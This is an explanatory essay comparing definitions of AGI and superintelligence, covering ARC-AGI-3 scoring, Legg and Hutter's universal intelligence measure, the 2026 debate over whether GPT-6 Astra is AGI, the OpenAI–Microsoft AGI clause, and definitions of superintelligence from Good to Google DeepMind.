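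The designers left out letters, numerals and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make the games unlike existing video games and unlike one another. The 25 public games are for demonstration. Scoring uses 110 private games, which are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people. For each completed level, the scorer divides the human baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 earns 25% for the level. One that takes 100 would earn 1%, but evaluators stop a model once it has used five times the baseline, to save money. An unfinished level earns nothing. The scorer caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, so that a system gains little from an accidental shortcut.

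Later levels count for more of the score. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 and the fifth for 5/15. A system that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25%, while one that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

Ten members of the public tried each game, without instructions, at a test centre in San Francisco. They received a fee for the session and five dollars for each game they solved. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken, counting only the people who completed it. If five people finished in 20, 25, 30, 45 and 80 actions, the baseline is 30.

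The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that for each game, at least two of the ten testers finished every level. Many games had six or more successful players, but most people may have failed some games. The comparison is therefore with a typical successful player. An ordinary person who played all the private games would probably score well below 100%, because they would fail some completely.

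The test also measures less than Chollet's formula. It counts moves, but not the data a model trained on or how much computing it does between moves. A system that calculates for an hour before each move can get the same score as a person who takes two seconds. The foundation relies on the novelty of the private games to limit the advantage of prior training, and it publishes each system's running cost alongside its score.

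The foundation also tests models without a specially built harness, whereas Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whole systems. In early trials, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concludes that such a harness contains its designers' understanding of particular games. The two results fit that explanation, but a different harness might still help with unfamiliar games in general. Without a harness, the best models scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026, though newer models have since scored higher.

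### Universal intelligence

Chollet measures intelligence over tasks that matter to people. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that made no reference to people. They condensed about 70 existing definitions into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed it mathematically in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. The environment is whatever sends the observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a reward if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is correct half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The goal does not need a separate description, because the environment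 determines what earns a reward.

The universal intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score.
- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any such history.
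- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
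- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone who is asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but we would not consider 58 the intelligent answer. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average under these weights.

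Narrow systems score badly. Deep Blue would get a high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and the program would get little reward anywhere else. A crude learner that only records which actions led to reward after each observation would score higher, since it could exploit simple patterns in many environments. Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would rank, but suggested that a human might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, because so much of the brain specialises in processing information from the senses.

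AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already described, gets the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It works out all the ways the future could go in each environment, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build AIXI because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no program can find it for every case. Even if that problem were solved, the calculation would be far too large to carry out.

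For the same reason, no one can calculate an exact score for a real system. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Testers can try an agent on a finite sample of environments, but they have to decide how to draw the sample. The measure is still useful in theory, and Google DeepMind researchers have used it to place ASI on its scale.

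### The choice of reference machine

The formula leaves some room for human preferences because somebody has to choose the reference machine, and the weights depend on that choice. A program that is short on one machine may be longer on another, just as an idea that has a single word in one language may take a sentence in another.

Suppose there are only three environments, and two agents, A and B, earn these rewards in them:

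| Environment | Complexity and weight on machine 1 | Complexity and weight on machine 2 | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit, 1/2 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2 bits, 1/4 | 1 bit, 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third | 3 bits, 1/8 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Score on machine 1** | | | **0.5125** | **0.475** |
| **Score on machine 2** | | | **0.3375** | **0.5** |

On machine 1, A scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.5125. This beats B's 0.475, even though B is better in two of the three environments. Switching to machine 2 swaps the complexities of the first two environments without changing either agent. A's score falls to 0.3375 and B's rises to 0.5, so B becomes the more intelligent agent.

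Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of machine matters little. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to an environment's complexity. They say the program will be short for reasonable machines. A few extra bits hardly matter in a description thousands of bits long, but they have a large effect on the weights, because a difference of only ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

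An extreme choice of reference machine can make the measure absurd. Suppose the designer builds in chess, so that the one-bit program "0" describes chess and every other program starts with "1". Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together have at most 1/2. Deep Blue could score nearly 0.5 from chess alone, more than a brilliant all-round learner that lost every chess game.

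A rule for choosing the machine would exclude such tricks. Legg and Hutter's earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, simply picks one machine and keeps to it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats their suggestion to use the machine with the fewest internal states. It also points out that AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Choosing the smallest machine would make the result definite, but it is hard to see why that machine should give the correct weights.

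*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also criticises how much weight Legg and Hutter's measure gives to simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in those at or below 100 bits. Legg and Hutter intended to favour simple environments, but this makes their measure an odd guide to how a system would manage a hospital or a court case, where a short program is unlikely to capture what matters.

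### Is anything general?

Goertzel's concession that no real intelligence is totally general has a mathematical counterpart in the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems show that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally. If a learner sees two lights, both off, and has to predict whether a third will be on, two patterns fit what it has seen, one with the third light on and one with it off. If both are equally likely, any rule for guessing is right half the time. A learner can do better only by assuming that some patterns are more likely than others, and it will do worse wherever that assumption is false.

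Majumdar (2026) argues mathematically in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim of AGI is undefined unless it specifies the weight of each task, a measure of performance and a budget for resources such as computing and practice. Majumdar's own definition requires a system to succeed on most of the weighted tasks and to have other properties, such as learning a new task from limited practice and benefiting from earlier tasks.

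The proof that AGI is relative uses a system that does well at one task and badly at another. The system passes if all the weight is on the first task and fails if all of it is on the second. The proof is correct, but nobody would call either one-task test a test of generality. The example of agents A and B is more convincing because the ranking reverses even though both sets of weights cover the same three environments.

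Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the weights can destroy a system's status as an AGI, but the theorem proves something weaker. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks by weight, the proof needs a change that moves more than 5% of the weight onto tasks the system fails. A system that fails on 1% would still qualify after somebody moved 4% of the weight onto a task it cannot do. An arbitrarily small change would be enough only for a system already at the 5% limit.

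The usual reply to the no-free-lunch argument is that some possible problems arise more often than others in the real world. For example, a rule could assign "yes" or "no" to each string of 20 zeros and ones. Almost every such rule has no pattern, so the only way to learn it would be to memorise the answers for about a million strings. Nobody needs to solve such problems. As Chollet points out, the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment, and the tasks that arise in it are not an even sample of all conceivable tasks. A learner that assumes objects persist and causes have regular effects can do well on an enormous range of the tasks that do arise. The theorems' conclusion also does not apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because it gives more weight to simple environments.

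The reply shows that broad learning is possible, but not that people are the model of it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is "not general in any meaningful way". Like Pennachin and Goertzel, they trace our abilities to our evolutionary past, and add that we fail to notice what we cannot do. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever but cannot compete with the best chess programs. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

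The example shows a limit on how well people play chess, which is a matter of height. It is weaker evidence of a limit on breadth, since people can at least learn chess, along with plumbing and advanced mathematics. Chollet has an example that fits the argument better. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a simple rule of always moving to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look very similar, but only the first resembles anything our ancestors needed to do.

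Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly answered LeCun in December 2025 and, according to Goldfeder and colleagues, accused him of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence means acting well in all computable environments, and Hassabis did not claim that people have it. He argued that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind of intelligence, because with finite time, memory and attention they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

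Neither side's standard helps much in deciding what counts as AGI. Hassabis's is too easy to meet, because even Chollet's lookup-table program could master any video game with unlimited memory and data. The standard from LeCun's side is too hard, because it includes all the patternless problems that no finite system could master and nobody wants solved. It is more useful to ask how much people can learn in a lifetime, among problems that actually arise, which is a great deal but not everything. Chollet accordingly treats generality as a matter of degree within a stated range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues call his phrase "general in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms, but this part of the dispute is more about the word "general" than the facts.

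### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". This means a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. The system does not have to be good at everything from the start. For example, a system that knows no accountancy today but could learn it in a week and then outperform every accountant would meet the definition for that task.

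They want a goal that is achievable, consistent and measurable, and find that each existing definition of AGI fails at least one of these criteria. OpenAI's definition, for example, would require tests on an ever-growing list of tasks. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition unachievable because no system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. But that definition doesn't require a perfect score. Universal intelligence is a scale that ranks every agent, and an agent can rank above people while scoring far below AIXI.

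Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring how fast a system acquires new skills. Measuring speed in hours has the drawback that Chollet identified, because developers can buy a better result. A program that plays a million practice games overnight has learned in a few hours, but it needed a huge number of attempts. The same method would be useless for a skill such as surgery, in which each attempt is expensive and may hurt someone. Goldfeder and colleagues also include tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility". They leave the definition of utility to others, mentioning economic value and social agreement as possibilities, so somebody would still have to choose the tasks, as with the definitions they reject.

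They expect specialised systems to achieve the most, because a system with limited resources does worse on each task when it has to cover many. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on one scientific problem. They concede that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. If a single learning system had produced both AIs, however, Chollet would attribute the intelligence to that system rather than to the AIs it produced.

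## Whether AGI has arrived, judged by each definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model can operate a computer, write software and help prove new theorems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought it qualified as AGI, and others disagreed within days. Whether it qualifies depends on the definition, and for several definitions nobody has yet collected the evidence needed to decide.

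### Claims and denials

Greg Brockman of OpenAI said of AGI, "I think we're there," but left readers to decide for themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. This is looser than the charter's definition because it mentions neither autonomy nor work. Brockman was more tentative in other remarks, such as "I think it might be about this model" (Slashdot, *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts*, 2026). He later wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

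Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted on X that "AGI has arrived." In the same post, reproduced in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, he wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more would come online next. Huang sells those processors, so he has a commercial reason to celebrate. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* points out that he had announced AGI before, and that not long before this post he had called the term effectively meaningless.

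Gary Marcus, whose tests for AGI include understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. He called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Marcus proposed his own ten-point definition and said Astra met only one or two of the points.

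The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, took a position between the two. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation describes Astra as a major step forward but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". This carries some weight because Astra's result on the foundation's test was the most widely quoted evidence that AGI had arrived.

Brockman's and Huang's claims are about the September model. OpenAI has since produced a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

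### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, and a player scores well by finishing them in few moves. On the day OpenAI released Astra, ARC Prize reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. Astra scored higher with the second harness because it could remember more.

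OpenAI had complained about this in July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but once this history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. A model might work out that a blue block opens a door, fail to write it down, and have to work it out again on the next move.

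The Provider Adapter turns on two features that OpenAI uses in its own products. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the history grows too long, it uses compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
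|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness mattered far more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 percentage points above its best result with the Standard harness. That setting should leave little private reasoning to keep, so presumably much of the gain came from a better record of earlier play. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

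ARC Prize defends the Standard harness for giving every company's model the same minimal conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that a test should use the settings people use in practice. Neither feature contains any knowledge of the games, so ARC Prize's objection to the Duke University harness does not apply here. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that any developer can turn these features on.

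The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the people who played the games remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. The Standard harness is more like testing someone who forgets everything after each move and has to rely on a notepad. The lower score, 62.7%, is still useful because it suggests that Astra is only moderately good at choosing what to write down, a skill that a nurse needs when handing over patients at the end of a shift.

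Even 62.7% may be better than an ordinary person would do. Using official records of play on the easier public games, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. That estimate is plausible because the human baseline counts only people who finished, although OpenAI benefits from a low human figure. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer moves than that baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in this kind of efficiency for longer.

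OpenAI's launch table made a widely repeated but unfair comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. Turning on the two features had already raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Next Web also reports that a rival model, Claude Opus 5, went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. If finishing these games with suitable software were enough to make a system an AGI, Claude Opus 5 would qualify as well as Astra.

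### Work

For the charter's standard of autonomous work better than people's, the most relevant results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, come from three tests:

- **Agents' Last Exam**, a set of realistic office tasks. Astra scored 59.3%, against 53.6% for Sol.
- **AutomationBench**, which measures whether a model can carry out a workflow of several steps instead of just answering a question about it. Astra scored 41.4%, more than twice Sol's 18.1%.
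- **OSWorld 2.0**, a test of operating a computer. Astra scored 72.6%, with credit for partly finished tasks, and took about 40 minutes a task. Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

These are clear improvements, but OpenAI's table compares Astra only with other models. An experienced office worker might score 35% on AutomationBench, below Astra's 41.4%, or 95%, well above it. Astra's score therefore doesn't prove that it falls short of the charter's definition, but showing that it meets the definition would require a comparison with people.

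The scores also provide little evidence about autonomy. OpenAI describes Astra as asking questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waiting for the user before consequential decisions. A good employee does the same, so this should not disqualify it. The relevant measure is how often somebody has to step in because the system has gone wrong, which benchmark scores don't capture. Astra also works only through a computer, while the charter's definition includes physical work.

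Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, got more mixed results than OpenAI did. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61 on the company's general index, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On long pieces of office and research work, Astra gained about 80 points on the Elo scale, a rating system that comes from chess. It lost roughly as many on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic value, and did worse than Sol on banking support and scientific programming. The economic benchmark is the closest of these tests to the charter's definition. These results make it hard to explain why AGI should have arrived with Astra and not with Sol or Fable 5.1.

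Reliability is harder to judge because results vary so much between tests. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark, the hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model makes things up, fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra. On OpenAI's internal test, Astra's rate was only 4.2%. According to The Next Web's summary of Fortune's findings, OpenAI changed this figure to 2% in the published announcement on launch day and later changed it back, and it altered four other figures after publication. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. Two Stanford researchers found that OpenAI had not disclosed even the number of questions in the internal test. Outsiders cannot check the 4.2%, so it is weak evidence that Astra can be trusted to work unsupervised.

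### Abilities and learning

Astra perhaps has a better claim to meet Morris and colleagues' definition of Competent AGI than any of the other definitions. It requires neither physical work nor autonomy, but a system must at least match the median skilled adult on most tasks. In mathematics, Astra is clearly above that level. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240. But mathematics is a small part of what skilled adults do, and nobody has measured Astra's percentile on a broad and agreed list of tasks.

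Definitions that require every mental ability are harder to meet. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for storing new memories, and their project page has no score for Astra. Astra's memory has improved in some ways. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, it can keep notes through a long project and search earlier parts of the conversation. It also scored 96.3% on a test of finding particular passages in conversations of up to about a million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes).

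Hendrycks and colleagues would probably regard searchable notes as a way round Astra's weakness in memory storage, while Burnell and colleagues might give the notes full credit. If an accountant corrects Astra's treatment of a tax rule on Monday, good notes may help it get the rule right on Friday in the same project. A person would also apply the lesson to other clients and usually get quicker at similar corrections. If Hendrycks and colleagues still gave Astra nothing for memory storage, its total could not exceed 90%, even with full marks for everything else.

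ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence of efficient learning, but only in small games with a fixed goal, where the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The foundation says the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

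Elon Musk moved the debate on from AGI by announcing that superintelligence had arrived. He did not identify the system he meant, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. Yann LeCun replied in November 2026 with driving as an example of a skill that machines do not learn efficiently. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, he said, while no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, despite billions of hours of training data.

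NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* reports one reader's objection that the teenager has had 17 years of training. The objection is fair, and Chollet's formula also accounts for what a learner already knows. But 17 years is only about 150,000 hours, including sleep, so the teenager still learns from far less experience than machines do. Another reader pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, so machines have learned much of the skill. LeCun's example is more relevant to the phrases "any skill" and "as efficiently" than to Astra, which nobody designed to drive.

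The same evidence leads to different verdicts:

| Definition | What is missing for Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: autonomous and better than humans at most valuable work | Comparisons with people, physical work, a measure of how often people must step in | Not shown |
| OpenAI's looser wording: generally smarter than humans | A list of tasks and a comparison group | Too vague to judge |
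| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Percentiles on a broad set of tasks | Plausible but unproven |
| METR: as good as an expert at nearly all non-physical work | Evidence from projects that take months | Not shown |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A published score, and probably lasting memory | Probably not met |
| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Tests alongside a representative sample of adults | No result |
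| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | Skills outside small, closed games | Shown only for the games |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | A threshold, and any way to calculate the score | No yes-or-no answer |
| Replacing people in practically any industrial or military operation (Gubrud) | Physical and many supervisory tasks | Not met |
| Marcus's ten points | Eight or nine of the ten | Not met, by his count |

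The table contains no clear yes, but it also does not show that Astra is far from AGI. Four entries are open because nobody has done the measurement or because the definition does not allow one. Comparing Astra with a few hundred skilled adults on a broad set of office tasks could settle whether it qualifies as Competent AGI. The comparison would be expensive, but it would probably cost much less than training the model.

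Forecasts of AGI also vary with the wording. The forecasting site Metaculus has one question about "weakly general AI" and another about the "first general AI system". The weaker standard combines a conversation test, a language puzzle, school mathematics and an old video game, all of which a program can attempt without a body. The stronger one includes a longer and more hostile conversation test, and requires the system to assemble a model car from instructions when given suitable robotic equipment. A forecast for the second is therefore partly a forecast about robotics, and a breakthrough in mathematics might bring the first date forward without changing the second.

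### The Microsoft contract

For nearly seven years, a large commercial agreement also depended on what AGI meant. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain, at Microsoft's expense, from a definition of AGI that was easy to meet.

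The charter's definition is too vague to settle such a dispute. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial threshold the year before. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

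The profit threshold was less precise than it sounds, because the reported wording required only the ability to generate the money. OpenAI could have claimed that a new model had this ability before it earned anything, and Microsoft could have disputed the sales forecast. The threshold also had little to do with generality, as Hendrycks and colleagues objected. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) gives the charter's wording as the clause's definition and does not mention profits, so published accounts of the contract differ.

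The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify it, as Microsoft (2025) announced. Several things depended on the outcome:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
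- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI achieved AGI before then.

The panel prevented OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights just by announcing that AGI had arrived, and the guarantee until 2032 reduced what Microsoft could lose. But the experts would still have needed a definition. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition had not changed.

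OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement on 27 April 2026. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, which The Irish Times puts at 20%. The payments are capped and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own sales. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is gone, and the technology journalist Foley (2026) reads the new wording the same way in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

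The change does not show that either company thought AGI was close. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate reason for the talks was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon. But a person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause.

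Brockman made his claim about Astra a little over four months later. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the expert panel, and payments between the two companies would have depended on its decision. Under the April terms, OpenAI owes Microsoft the same share whether or not Astra is AGI.

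## Artificial superintelligence: how far above people, and which people

A system can meet most definitions of AGI by matching people, but an ASI has to be far better than them. A definition of ASI therefore needs to include how much better the system must be, and than whom. Writers have compared it with the cleverest person alive, the best expert in each field, people in general and, most recently, an organisation of tens of thousands of experts. These standards differ so much that a system could be a superintelligence by one and fall well short by another.

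### The cleverest person

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He called this an intelligence explosion. He also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

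Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start the same process, even if it wrote poetry badly. The definition is also too strict in covering "all" intellectual activities. Noughts and crosses is an intellectual activity that a careful child can play perfectly, so no machine could far surpass her at it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence more loosely in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. "Practically every" allows for exceptions such as noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly. The mention of social skills excludes a machine that is brilliant at science but hopeless with people. Bostrom left open what the intellect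 was made of and whether it was conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and they are much worse than a single brain at some tasks, such as holding a conversation.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This version no longer mentions the best human brains. Bostrom probably did not mean to weaken the standard, since the systems he discusses are far beyond any expert. But people often quote the sentence alone, and taken literally it could describe a system that greatly exceeds ordinary adults while performing worse than specialists.

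### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom also distinguished three ways a mind could be far above ours. One is speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, such a mind could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The half-second a dropped cup takes to hit the floor would feel to it like more than an hour.

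A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, with a difference in kind roughly like that between people and chimpanzees. A thousand chimpanzees with a thousand years to think would not work out what a prime number is, so more minds and more time do not always make up for a difference in quality.

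Each form suits different work. Bostrom's examples of tasks for a collective are building a space shuttle and running a hamburger franchise, which managers can split into thousands of smaller jobs. More workers help much less with a proof that depends on one idea. Bostrom thought any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so their differences would matter most early on.

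### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say more than Good and Bostrom about what intelligence does. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides it into prediction, which is working out what you will observe before you observe it, and steering, which is finding actions that lead to an outcome you have chosen. A harbour pilot, for example, predicts how the tide will push a ship and steers it to the right berth. Yudkowsky and Soares call a mind superintelligent if it is much more capable than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem, at least where there is room to improve substantially on human performance.

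That last condition explicitly allows for cases such as noughts and crosses. It could exempt a great deal, because some researchers think that many practical tasks leave little room to do better than trained people. In the division into prediction and steering, goals come in through steering. Two equally skilled pilots may take a ship to different ports because they have different goals, whereas two excellent forecasters with the same evidence should make similar forecasts. A definition of superintelligence in these terms therefore covers how well a system reaches its goals without specifying what they are.

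### Tens of thousands of experts

None of these definitions gives a number, but Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, by fourteen researchers including Legg and Hutter, comes closer. It places AGI at roughly the level of the median individual. An ASI has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It also has to be faster than they are, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, and do all this on virtually every task people care about.

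Suppose the group has 20,000 members and is trying to design a better battery. In ten years they put in 200,000 years of expert work. The ASI would have to produce a better design within about a year. This is much more demanding than the top level on Morris and colleagues' grid, which requires a system to outperform every individual. A system could beat every battery chemist at any task a single chemist can do and still achieve less than the whole field.

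The researchers compared ASI with a group because one ASI might consist of millions of instances working in parallel, as today's language models do, and because they wanted to avoid arguing about where an individual ends and a collective begins. The group stands for the best that people could achieve, whether through one outstanding person or a team of the ideal size. For writing a sonnet, the comparison would probably be with a single poet, because involving the other 19,999 people would make the work harder.

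The date is there because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on human ability keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and giving it the task. Fixing the technology at 2010 is meant to rule this out. The word "current" in Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence served a similar purpose. He thought that modern civilisation might count as a collective superintelligence compared with Stone Age humanity, but not by the standard of its own time.

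The 2010 limit is less restrictive than it looks, because the experts have ten years to invent things. Real researchers started with the technology of 2010 and by 2020 had built a version of AlphaFold that predicted many protein shapes very accurately, though they had newer chips. To outperform the imaginary group at this task, an ASI might have to beat both human biochemists and something like AlphaFold.

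The researchers rejected an alternative definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people helping it. This definition doesn't need a date, since people may use whatever tools they like. But its bar could be much higher than the one they adopted, because people working with an advanced AI may still improve on what it does alone long after it has surpassed any unaided organisation. They also thought the name would mislead, because even if people could no longer improve the system's answers, somebody would still have to use it to produce things that people want.

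Nobody can run the test the researchers adopted, because it would take tens of thousands of experts, ten years and a way to make them forget everything invented since 2010. They treat it as an illustration and say that intelligence is a continuum on which the exact threshold matters little, an idea they take from universal intelligence. This approach is good enough for discussing how AI might develop after AGI, but it would be of little use to a court.

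### Four test cases

The definitions disagree most clearly on systems that are far above people in only one respect. Consider four of them:

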